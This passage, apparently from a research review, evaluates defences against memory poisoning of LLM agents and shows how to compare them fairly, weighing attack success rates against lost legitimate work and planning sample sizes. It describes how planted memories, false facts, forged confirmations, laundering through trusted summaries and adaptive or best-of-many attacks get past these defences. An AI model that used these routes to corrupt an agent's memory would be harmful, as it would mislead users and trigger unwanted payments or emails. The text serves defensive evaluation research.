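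Of the five defences with an attack success rate of zero, only Xu and colleagues' own, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), was useful. Like TMA-NM, it relies on source labels that the platform assigns and the memory writer cannot change. Riskier actions require more trust. A memory from an external source is enough for reading a page, but sending, deleting, buying or changing a password needs a recorded confirmation from the user. If several memories match the details of an action, PPMF uses the trust level of the least trusted one.

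Xu and colleagues compared it with simpler defences, including a content filter that blocks memories containing web addresses or words about subjects such as payments, passwords and deletion.

| Test | Attacks / legitimate tasks | ASR, no defence | ASR, content filter | False blocks, content filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written cases | 30 / 12 | 93.3% | 20.0% | 50% |
| Disguised cases | 30 / 12 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
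| Web sandbox | 20 / 5 | 100% | 30.0% | 100% |
| Recorded agent runs | 629 / 97 | 100% | 51.8% | 22.7% |

The same keyword filter blocks anywhere from none to all of the legitimate tasks, depending on their wording. It flags memories by subject, and legitimate purchases use the same words as fraudulent ones. In the disguised cases, which avoid those words, the filter has no false blocks because it blocks nothing. A low false-block rate is therefore no more informative on its own than a low attack success rate. A language-model judge would probably block fewer legitimate tasks and miss fewer attacks than this crude filter.

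PPMF had an ASR of 0% and no false blocks in all these tests, but it needs complete records. When the experimenters hid the source information for 20% of the memories, no attack succeeded, but the success rate on legitimate tasks fell to 81.4%. PPMF treats a memory with a missing label as untrusted, so it lost roughly one task for every missing record. Wrong labels let attacks through. The ASR rose to 8.8% when 10% of confirmations were forged, and to 11.2% when 10% of risk labels were set too low.

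Retrieval can cause false blocks even if every label is correct. Xu and colleagues added 20 irrelevant memories to each of the recorded runs. When the agent retrieved ten memories, it completed 79.4% of legitimate tasks, because the search often missed the memory that held the user's confirmation. Retrieving 20 raised the figure to 99.0%, but that would be almost every memory in such a small store. An assistant with thousands of memories could not fix the problem this way.

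In the test where the undefended agent completed one of 24 legitimate tasks, the agent with PPMF completed all 24. A defence alone could not achieve that improvement. PPMF also changes the instructions for writing memories, and the new notes presumably kept details that the old ones had lost. The two agents therefore differ in their memories as well as in the gate.

### A memory can become useless without the attacker winning

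So far the attacker has wanted a particular action. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, studies false facts, and measures how much of the memory's value survives them:

utility retained = accuracy under attack ÷ accuracy without the attack

The test uses LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated the same wrong answer, for example, that the user has 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the memory store. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%, so the memory retained 35% of its utility.

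An ASR would normally count only the answers that repeat the false fact. If the conflicting memories led the agent to say it didn't know, the attack would count as a failure, even though the user still didn't get the answer. Utility retained counts both outcomes as losses, but it scores an honest "I don't know" no better than a confident wrong answer, so a tester needs both figures.

The memory system is Karunanidhi's own Aegis, which screens each entry before storing it. In a separate test, the screening caught 83.2% of hidden instructions and flagged only 1.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. It stopped none of the 360 false memories. A filter cannot tell a wrong number of playlists from a right one unless it already has the correct number.

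Aegis has another defence, which ranks trusted memories higher when the agent searches:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms

Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. If the other terms are equal, a trusted memory ranks above an untrusted one only if the untrusted one's lead in similarity is less than

0.7 × w_t ÷ w_s

With the default weights, this limit is 0.7 × 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories were worded like the questions, which gave them a lead of 0.32, and the default ranking had almost no effect. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the limit to 0.544, and tried the new weights on three versions of the store.

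| What carries the untrusted label | Accuracy, ranking off | Accuracy, stronger ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false memories | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| The false memories and many harmless ones | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The memories that hold the true answers (no attack) | 85.8% | 4.2% |

In the last row, the ranking removed every memory that contained an answer. The agent mostly said it didn't know, which is better than inventing an answer, but the memory was nearly worthless. Attack success rate can't measure this failure, because there was no attack.

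Karunanidhi points out that the 70% in the middle row is an upper bound, for a related reason. None of the harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, so removing them only made the right memories easier to find.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, since any weight strong enough to push down the attacker's memories would also push down genuine ones from untrusted sources. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only two settings. The suggested alternative, not yet built, is a cap on how many of the retrieved memories may be untrusted. In the undefended test, the agent retrieved 15 memories for each question, including all three false ones (20%), so a cap of three would have changed nothing.

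### Corrections from a source nobody trusts

A memory that stores beliefs instead of text has the same difficulty. Nous, the system described in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026), assigns a probability to each possible value of a fact, such as 87% that a person works for one company and 8% for another. Each new claim shifts these probabilities, and more reliable claims shift them further.

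If the system judges reliability from wording, an attacker only has to sound sure. One confidently phrased false claim scored 0.96. Singh therefore uses the lower of two scores:

reliability = min(source score, content score)

With this rule, a flood of repeated false claims had an ASR of 0%, compared with 100% for simpler memories. Laundering defeats the rule if a trusted agent summarises a false claim and the summary gets that agent's source score. Preventing this requires a record of each memory's lineage, which Singh describes but did not build.

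The rule will also hold back true corrections. Suppose web pages have a source score of 0.2. A false claim and an accurate correction, both worded confidently, would each get min(0.2, 0.96) = 0.2. If a company moves and announces it only on its website, the agent may keep using the old address until a more trusted source confirms the new one.

### Confirmations are neither successes nor failures

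TMA-NM's corroboration rule, which Louck calls elevation, addresses this problem. When Louck removed it, the ASR stayed at 0%, but utility fell from 96% to 77%. Measuring only attack success would therefore miss the rule's effect. Removing the origin labels instead left utility at 96%, but attacks succeeded as often as with no defence.

The size of the drop depends on the share of test tasks that need elevation. If removing elevation blocks all of those tasks and no others, they made up about 20% (1 − 77 ÷ 96) of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. On a workload where they made up half, utility would fall to 48%.

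When no trusted source confirms a legitimate action, TMA-NM asks the user. The 100% utility Louck reports for TMA-NM in the main benchmark covers only actions that trusted sources confirmed. TMA-NM automatically approved none of the legitimate actions that lacked confirmation, while the undefended agent approved them all. Louck considers this correct behaviour against fraud. That is reasonable for a payment to a new account, but asking for approval still takes up the user's time.

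Suppose that out of 100 legitimate actions, a defence allows 70, refuses 5 and sends 25 to the user, who approves them all. Its utility is 95% if approvals count as successes and 70% if they count as failures, so two papers could report different utilities for the same defence. Reporting how many actions were allowed, refused and sent to the user avoids this ambiguity.

Confirmations also affect security. If a defence refuses 40 out of 100 attacks and sends the other 60 to the user, its ASR is 0% only if the user rejects all 60. A user who wrongly approves one in ten would raise it to 6%. Louck assumes that the attacker does not control the approval channel, and Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who trick a user into a genuine confirmation. Neither study measures how often users approve attacks by mistake, which probably happens more as requests become more frequent.

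### Are the legitimate tasks hard enough?

Many of the perfect utility scores follow from the choice of tasks. None of MemLineage's four harmless workflows contains a sensitive action with an untrusted ancestor. The legitimate tasks in PPMF's main comparison came with the confirmation it requires, and the tasks behind TMA-NM's 100% score had the two trusted sources it requires. Such tasks can reveal a programming error, but they can't show how much useful work the rule itself prevents.

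Xu and colleagues ran 250 further cases to check for unnecessary approval requests. PPMF made no requests in 200 of them and exactly one in each of the 50 that lacked a confirmation. These results also follow directly from the rule, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they are little evidence of how PPMF would affect open-ended work.

Even in the four easy workflows, MemLineage's stricter setting for memories with no recorded parent blocks the user's own reminder to send an email, because the user saved the reminder directly.

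Defences lost more useful work in tests where legitimate tasks broke the defence's rule. These included the tests with the 13 mixed contexts, the store with true answers from untrusted sources, and the legitimate entries that Rahman and Kim worded like forgeries. SENTINEL blocked many of those entries. A demanding set of tasks would include a supplier's email about a real change of account number, a shared document whose steps the user wants the agent to follow, and a web page that corrects an outdated fact.

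Standard memory benchmarks may contain too few corrections to earlier information. Singh replaced the belief update in Nous with a rule that keeps the latest value. Accuracy did not fall on three conversations from LoCoMo, a widely used benchmark, because ordinary conversations rarely contain contradictions. A defence that ignored every correction could therefore do well on such a test.

Measured utility also depends on the scoring method. Nous averaged 32 points on LoCoMo when Singh scored its answers by the words they shared with the correct ones, and 60 when a language model judged the same answers. That gap is larger than most of the utility losses reported for defences, so utility figures from different scoring methods are not comparable.

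### Plotting attack success against utility

A graph with ASR on the horizontal axis and task utility on the vertical axis can show the trade-off. The best position is the top left corner. The undefended agent usually appears towards the top right, and a defence that blocks everything is at the bottom left, where both values are zero.

A straight line between those two points shows what random refusal would achieve. If a defence refuses a share q of all actions without looking at them, then

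ASR = (1 − q) × undefended ASR

utility = (1 − q) × undefended utility

A defence below this line does worse than refusing actions at random. In Xu and colleagues' web sandbox, where the undefended agent had an ASR and a utility of 100%, refusing 70% of actions at random would reduce both to 30%. The content filter also had an ASR of 30%, but its utility was zero. That zero could be due to chance, since there were only five legitimate tasks and random refusal would block all five about 17% of the time.

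One defence dominates another if it is at least as good at both blocking attacks and preserving useful work, and better at one of them. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, MemLineage dominates removing recall because both block every attack but only MemLineage keeps the harmless workflows. A defence with an adjustable threshold gives a curve, with one point for each setting. In Louck's sweep of the content detector, TMA-NM dominated the detector at every setting.

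In Louck's main benchmark, TMA-NM dominates the undefended agent on ASR and utility, but not when the share of legitimate actions completed without asking the user is added as a third measure. TMA-NM still dominates the lineage defence on all three measures, because neither defence automatically approved any of the unconfirmed actions.

If neither defence has both the lower ASR and the higher utility, the choice depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Suppose defence A has an ASR of 2% and a utility of 80%, while B has 8% and 95%. Over 1,000 legitimate tasks and one attack, A on average loses 150 more tasks than B and prevents 0.06 more successful attacks. A is the better choice only if a successful attack does more than 150 ÷ 0.06 = 2,500 times as much damage as a lost task. That could be true for an agent that makes large payments, but it is very unlikely for one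 that books meeting rooms.

The graph should also have a separate point for each model. Across Louck's eight models, the content detector lowered average utility only from 95.9% to 93.0%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 96% to 81%. No other model lost more than four points. The undefended attacks misled Claude least often, so it also had the least to gain from the detector.

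## How should a comparison of defence classes be designed?

We can use two attack success rates to rank two defences only if both rates measure the same quantity and measure it accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. They developed them for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but both conditions also apply to memory defences.

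### The quantity behind the rate

A measured rate is an estimate of something broader, which statisticians call the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues define it by a rule for success, a distribution of goals that attackers might pursue, and the conditions under which attackers work, such as their knowledge and resources. For a memory defence d, the estimand could be:

α(d) = probability that the harmful action goes ahead when defence d faces a scenario drawn from distribution D, under attacker conditions C

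A comparison is coherent only if it uses the same success rule, D and C for both defences. A rate of memory writes can't be coherently compared with a rate of unwanted emails, however large the samples are, because the two rates use different success rules. The comparison is valid only if the test cases represent D and the scoring follows the success rule.

Chouldechova and colleagues give as an example of poor validity a study of 17 jailbreak methods, which reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. They read the ten requests and found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A memory test can also count harmless behaviour as a successful attack. For example, if a planted note tells the agent to copy the finance team on invoices, an agent that obeys may be doing what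 its user wants.

Judge errors can also differ between systems. In another of their examples, two systems with the same true rate of 50% have measured rates of 46% and 60%, although the judge is 80% accurate on both. A tester should therefore check the judge separately for each defence.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure everywhere is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. Attack texts written to defeat one memory defence may hardly test another, so using different texts for each defence can be fairer than sending identical texts to all of them, provided that the attacker puts the same effort into attacking each one.

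They also warn against comparing rates across categories of harm, since one category may contain easier requests. The same applies to types of attack. If direct poisoning succeeds in 70% of attempts and grafting in 60%, the tester may just have written better poisoning texts.

### One attempt against the best of many

The attacker's budget is an easy condition to overlook. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study by Huang and colleagues that compared two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B. The older method, GCG, which adds an optimised string to the prompt, succeeded for 31% of requests. The newer method, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, succeeded for 89%.

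GCG got one response per request. The newer method got 392 (8 responses under each of 49 settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising one. If each response has only a 1% chance of being harmful and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one harmful response is

1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98

The two figures therefore can't show which method is better. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses counted as harmful. The best of the 17 methods in the other study reached 88% on this model, although with a different judge.

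They also found that two settings with the same single-attempt rate can differ greatly when the attacker has many attempts. Applied to memory defences, with invented numbers and independent attempts, the effect looks like this:

| | One attempt | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A always fails in 10% of scenarios and never in the rest | 10% | 10% |
| Defence B fails 10% of the time in every scenario | 10% | 65% |

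A gate that applies a fixed rule to correct labels would probably behave more like A. A defence that samples memories at random, or relies on a language model's judgement, may behave more like B. A and B would score the same in a test with one attempt per scenario, although B protects much less against a persistent attacker.

Memory makes the attack budget even harder to define. A jailbreak attempt usually starts from a clean conversation, but a failed poisoning attempt may leave an entry in the store that helps the next attempt. "Ten attempts" could mean ten attempts on the same store or one attempt on each of ten separate copies. The tester should state which, along with the number of entries the attacker may plant, the number of later requests that could trigger them, and the number of trial runs allowed while preparing the attack.

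### Which cases count, and what an average means

Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, built a benchmark of 1,016 cases in which an agent turns past experiences into a short written policy and then uses it to make a decision. Each case has a clean and a poisoned version. The attacks intervene at five points, which Pan and colleagues call interfaces:

- Content: the attacker writes the stored policy directly.
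- Evidence: fabricated experiences replace some of the real ones.
- Scope: real experiences make a rule seem to apply more widely than it should.
- Selection: the attacker influences which real experiences the agent keeps.
- Path: the agent processes the same real experiences in a different order.

A question is eligible only if the agent gives the reference answer both with an empty memory and with the clean memory. ASR is the share of eligible questions for which the agent gives the attacker's answer when its memory is poisoned. The eligibility rule prevents an agent's ordinary mistakes from counting as successful attacks, but the eligible set differs between models. The next table shows results for two models answering in their own words, averaged over the five interfaces.

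| | Eligible questions | ASR, eligible questions | Same successes ÷ all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.3% | 65.0% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 67.7% | 61.9% | 42.1% |

DeepSeek looks more vulnerable by the first measure and Qwen by the second. The second is also an incomplete success rate, because it leaves out any attacks that worked on ineligible questions. Pan and colleagues report both measures and the share of questions that were eligible, so readers can see how much the choice of measure matters.

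A comparison should test every defence on the same set of questions, the ones that were eligible without a defence. If eligibility were reassessed under each defence, a defence that caused mistakes with clean memory would remove those questions from the denominator of its attack success rate. If a defence blocks a reply, the question stays in the set and counts as both a failed attack and a task error.

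Under the eligibility rule, the agent must answer every eligible question correctly with an empty memory, so a defence that erased the whole memory would score an ASR of 0% with no task errors. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't cover tasks that need memory. A comparison of defences has to include such tasks, or it will favour the defence that erases the most memory.

Pan and colleagues' results also show how an average can mislead. These are the multiple-choice results for DeepSeek with two defences they adapted to the benchmark: Task Shield, which checks whether instructions in memory and the agent's reply serve the user's task, and A-MemGuard, the consensus defence.

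| ASR | Content | Evidence | Scope | Selection | Path | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Task Shield | 30.3% | 60.7% | 63.8% | 63.6% | 53.0% | 54.3% |
| A-MemGuard | 31.7% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 50.6% |

A-MemGuard has the better average, but Task Shield does better at four of the five interfaces. Without the path attacks, the averages would be 54.6% for Task Shield and 57.9% for A-MemGuard. Pan and colleagues say their average is descriptive and does not estimate risk in deployed systems. The interfaces also require different kinds of access.

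### One comparison, from claim to controls

Suppose a company wants to choose between a content filter and a lineage gate for its office assistant. The next table lists the steps for comparing them and the support for each step. "Shown" means that a published study has demonstrated the problem the step addresses. "Recommended" means that researchers have advised the step, and "used" means that they have applied it. "Proposed" means that the step is a synthesis and still needs testing.

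| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| State the claim, the success rule and the attacker's access | Recommended by Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Give the attacker the same budget against every defence | Shown by Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Fix the model, memory system, starting memory and judge | Shown by *The Price of Safety* and Pan and colleagues |
| Include an undefended arm | Shown by Ouyang and Hou |
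| Run the undefended arm twice | Proposed |
| Include an arm that blocks everything | Proposed; Xu and colleagues showed the need |
| Test several chain lengths | Shown by Ouyang and Hou, with scripted scores only |
| Tune every defence equally, on separate cases | Proposed |
| Run every arm on the same scenarios | Used in *The Price of Safety* |
| Run a scripted stage, then a live one | Used by Ouyang and Hou |
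| Attack each defence adaptively | Shown by Nasr and colleagues |
| Test several versions of each class | Proposed |

The comparison should test a claim specific enough to be proved false, rather than a general one such as "lineage is safer". For example, the claim could be that when an outsider can place text only in documents and emails, and the agent rewrites that text three times, a particular lineage gate allows fewer unwanted payments and emails than a particular content filter. The tester should also state what the attacker knows and can do. In this example, the attacker knows how each defence works but can't read the memory, forge labels or pose as the user. Each attempt is limited to one planted document and one later request, and uses a fresh copy of the memory.

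Everything except the defence then stays the same, because any other change could be mistaken for an effect of the defence. An earlier version of the study in *The Price of Safety* ran one defence on a different model from the undefended baseline and reported that the defence lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A later baseline on the matching model showed that the change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points, and the remaining 1.5 could have been due to chance.

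The way the agent updates its memory matters at least as much. Pan and colleagues tested the path attacks on DeepSeek with four update rules, using the same experiences and questions. The ASR was 99.3% when the agent gave more weight to recent experiences and 0.0% when it processed the whole history together. Two papers testing a defence on the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they used different update rules.

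All arms should start from identical copies of a memory that already contains ordinary entries about the people and tasks in the attacks. Even then, two runs of the same system can give different results. In *The Price of Safety*, the provenance check never blocked anything, so that arm was in effect a second undefended run, yet its accuracy in one of the five conversations differed from the baseline by 9 points. Running the undefended arm twice would show how large a difference can arise without any defence. Alternating between the arms during the test would keep an unannounced update to a hosted model from affecting only one of them.

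The undefended arm shows whether the attacks work. The block-everything arm refuses every sensitive action, so its true ASR must be 0%. If its measured ASR is 3%, the scoring system has counted failed attacks as successes, and the other arms' results may contain similar errors. This arm also shows how many of the legitimate tasks need a sensitive action. If it completes 70% of the legitimate tasks, too few of them need one to show how much a gate interferes with legitimate work.

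### Attacks, tuning and the two stages

Each scenario has an attacker's goal, a source document, a later request and a legitimate task. The tester writes each scenario as direct poisoning, as grafting, and as multi-hop attacks with K = 1, 3 and 5. Keeping the goal and the later request the same across these versions makes it easier to see how the route into memory affects the results.

Not every form of attack applies to every memory system. Pan and colleagues also tested a memory that stores each experience separately and never merges them. Changing the order of the experiences altered none of 209 decisions, because this memory has no step where order could matter. They treat the attack as inapplicable instead of crediting the system with robustness. A system that always stores text unchanged should likewise get "not applicable" for K = 3 and K = 5, not 0%.

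Before the main test, the developers of each defence should get the same number of tuning cases, the same number of trial settings and the same computing budget. For example, they might get 100 attacks, 100 legitimate tasks and 20 settings to try. They would then keep the setting with the lowest ASR among those that let the agent complete at least 80% of the legitimate tasks. Where possible, the people who designed a defence should approve the version under test.

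Dash and colleagues come close to this by testing four prompt-injection defences, both in their original form and after retraining or adapting them for memory poisoning. None of the original versions combined a high detection rate with few false alarms. Reporting results for both versions lets readers distinguish a poor method from one designed for a different task.

The tuning cases must not appear in the main test. Suppose all 20 settings have a true ASR of 10%, and the tester tries each one on 50 different attacks. There is about a 50% chance that at least one setting will have a measured ASR of 2% or less by luck. Reporting that setting's tuning result would understate the defence's ASR by at least a factor of five.

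The next stage is scripted and should include cases in which the defence ought to fail, such as a missing lineage link. This stage can also catch faults in the test software. When *The Price of Safety* first combined its four defences, one lost access to the memory store and failed on every question. That fault caused a visible crash, but a silent fault could have looked like a real result. Scripted results should go in a separate table from live ones.

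For the multi-hop attacks in the live stage, the tester has the agent summarise the document the required number of times and logs every version. The log shows whether an attack failed because the gate blocked it or because a summary had already dropped the payload.

The adaptive arm gives an attacker the same number of trial runs against each defence. The attacker develops the attack texts on separate scenarios, then uses them once on the main ones. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some researchers publish success rates for the cases they used to develop the attack, while others publish rates for new cases. Running each set of texts against the undefended agent as well shows whether the texts have become less persuasive.

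Legitimate tasks go through every arm too, including some that strain each defence's rule.

### How many scenarios?

The sample size depends mostly on the smallest difference the tester needs to detect. For two separate groups of independent cases with true rates p₁ and p₂, a common approximation is:

n per arm ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². It corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To tell 10% from 5%:

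7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430

To tell 60% from 5%:

7.85 × (0.24 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.55² ≈ 8

A handful of cases can therefore show that a defence has an effect, but ranking two good defences takes hundreds. The approximation underestimates the number of cases needed when samples are very small. With 8 cases per arm, Fisher's exact test would detect a difference between attack success rates of 60% and 5% only about half the time. It needs 13 per arm to reach 80% power.

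Pairing means running both defences on the same scenarios and comparing the results scenario by scenario. This removes the effect of differences in difficulty between scenarios, which can be large. In *The Price of Safety*, undefended accuracy ranged from 48.5% to 80.0% across conversations, which would hide effects of a few points in an unpaired comparison.

In a paired test, only the scenarios in which the defences give different results help to rank them. Let b be the share in which only the first defence fails and c the share in which only the second fails. The number of scenarios needed is roughly:

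n ≈ 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] ÷ (b − c)²

The next table applies this to defences with true rates of 10% and 5%.

| How the failures overlap | b | c | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second defence fails only where the first also fails | 5% | 0% | 150 |
| The failures partly overlap | 7% | 2% | 275 |
| The failures are unrelated | 9.5% | 4.5% | 430 |
| The defences never fail on the same scenario | 10% | 5% | 460 |

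Pairing most reduces the number of scenarios needed per arm when two defences have similar weaknesses, as two versions of the same filter probably do. Defences from different classes often fail on different attacks, so pairing may reduce that number only slightly or even increase it. It is safer to plan for about 430 scenarios and treat any extra precision as a bonus. Even if the number per arm stays the same, pairing halves the number of scenarios the tester has to write, because both arms share them.

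These numbers refer to scenarios rather than runs, because runs of the same scenario are not independent. *The Price of Safety* runs every condition three times and takes the majority result for each question, which reduces noise but does not enlarge the sample.

One of its significance tests treats each of the five conversations as a single unit. If there were no effect, each conversation's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2 ÷ 32 = 0.0625, so even a defence that changed all five conversations in the same direction could not reach the usual 5% level.

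Confidence intervals should also account for related scenarios. Pan and colleagues calculate theirs by resampling whole cases, because one case can contain several questions. But their 1,016 cases come from only 235 underlying stories, and the same story can supply a case for more than one interface. For an average across interfaces, resampling whole stories would therefore be more cautious.

### A results table and the conclusions it supports

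The numbers in the next table are invented. The tester ran 440 independent scenarios in every form, with one attempt each, and 440 legitimate tasks that all need a sensitive action. The attack columns show ASR as the share of all attempts in which the harmful action went ahead.

| Invented results | Direct | Grafting | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 | Adaptive | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
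| No defence | 70% | 60% | 55% | 40% | 25% | 75% | 95% |
| No defence, repeated | 69% | 61% | 54% | 42% | 25% | 74% | 95% |
| Block everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Content filter | 5% | 30% | 35% | 30% | 20% | 45% | 90% |
| Lineage gate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 85% |

The control rows come first. They show that the attacks work without a defence, that the two undefended runs agree to within two points, and that the scoring produces no false alarms when the harness blocks every action. Differences between the defences are therefore worth examining.

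The tester named K = 3 as the main comparison in advance. Choosing it afterwards would allow the tester to pick the most flattering of six columns. The table must come with the paired counts for this comparison, which the percentages alone don't reveal:

| Invented results at K = 3 | Lineage gate failed | Lineage gate held |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter failed | 22 | 110 |
| Content filter held | 22 | 286 |

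In 110 scenarios only the filter failed, and in 22 only the gate failed. McNemar's test, which uses just these two numbers, gives a p-value far below 0.001. The difference in ASR is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 25. The original claim holds for this assistant, these versions of the defences and this kind of attacker.

At K = 5, both defences have an ASR of 20%, but their protection could still differ, so the paired counts matter here too. If each defence failed alone in 30 scenarios, the interval for the difference would run from about −3.5 to +3.5 points, which rules out a large advantage for either. The gate lowers ASR by 30 points at K = 3 but by only 5 at K = 5. Its labels may be disappearing during the extra rewritings, which can be checked in the logs.

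Several other conclusions are tempting but go too far:

| Conclusion | Why the table doesn't support it |
|---|---|
| The lineage gate is the better choice | It completes fewer legitimate tasks, so the choice also depends on how common and how harmful attacks are |
| An expert attacker would succeed against the gate 25% of the time | The figure covers one attacker with one budget, and a better attacker could do more damage |
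| The filter's overall risk is 27.5%, the average of its six attack columns | Real attackers won't necessarily use the six attacks equally often |
| Longer chains are safe because fewer attacks succeed | The attacker can choose a shorter chain |
| Lineage defences are better than content filters | The test included only one version of each |

The last of these is the claim that a comparison of classes is meant to test, and adding scenarios isn't enough to test it. Gao and colleagues found that the relative strength of defences also varies between model families, so the tester should repeat the comparison on several models and report each model's results separately. Testing a class also requires several independently built versions of it, because the versions are now the sample. Suppose three filters had ASRs of 12%, 30% and 41% at K = 3, and three lineage gates had ASRs of 6%, 10% and 38%.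 The company could still choose the gate with the 6% ASR after checking it on new scenarios. But the worst gate does worse than two of the filters, so these results would not justify advising other companies to buy any lineage defence over any filter.
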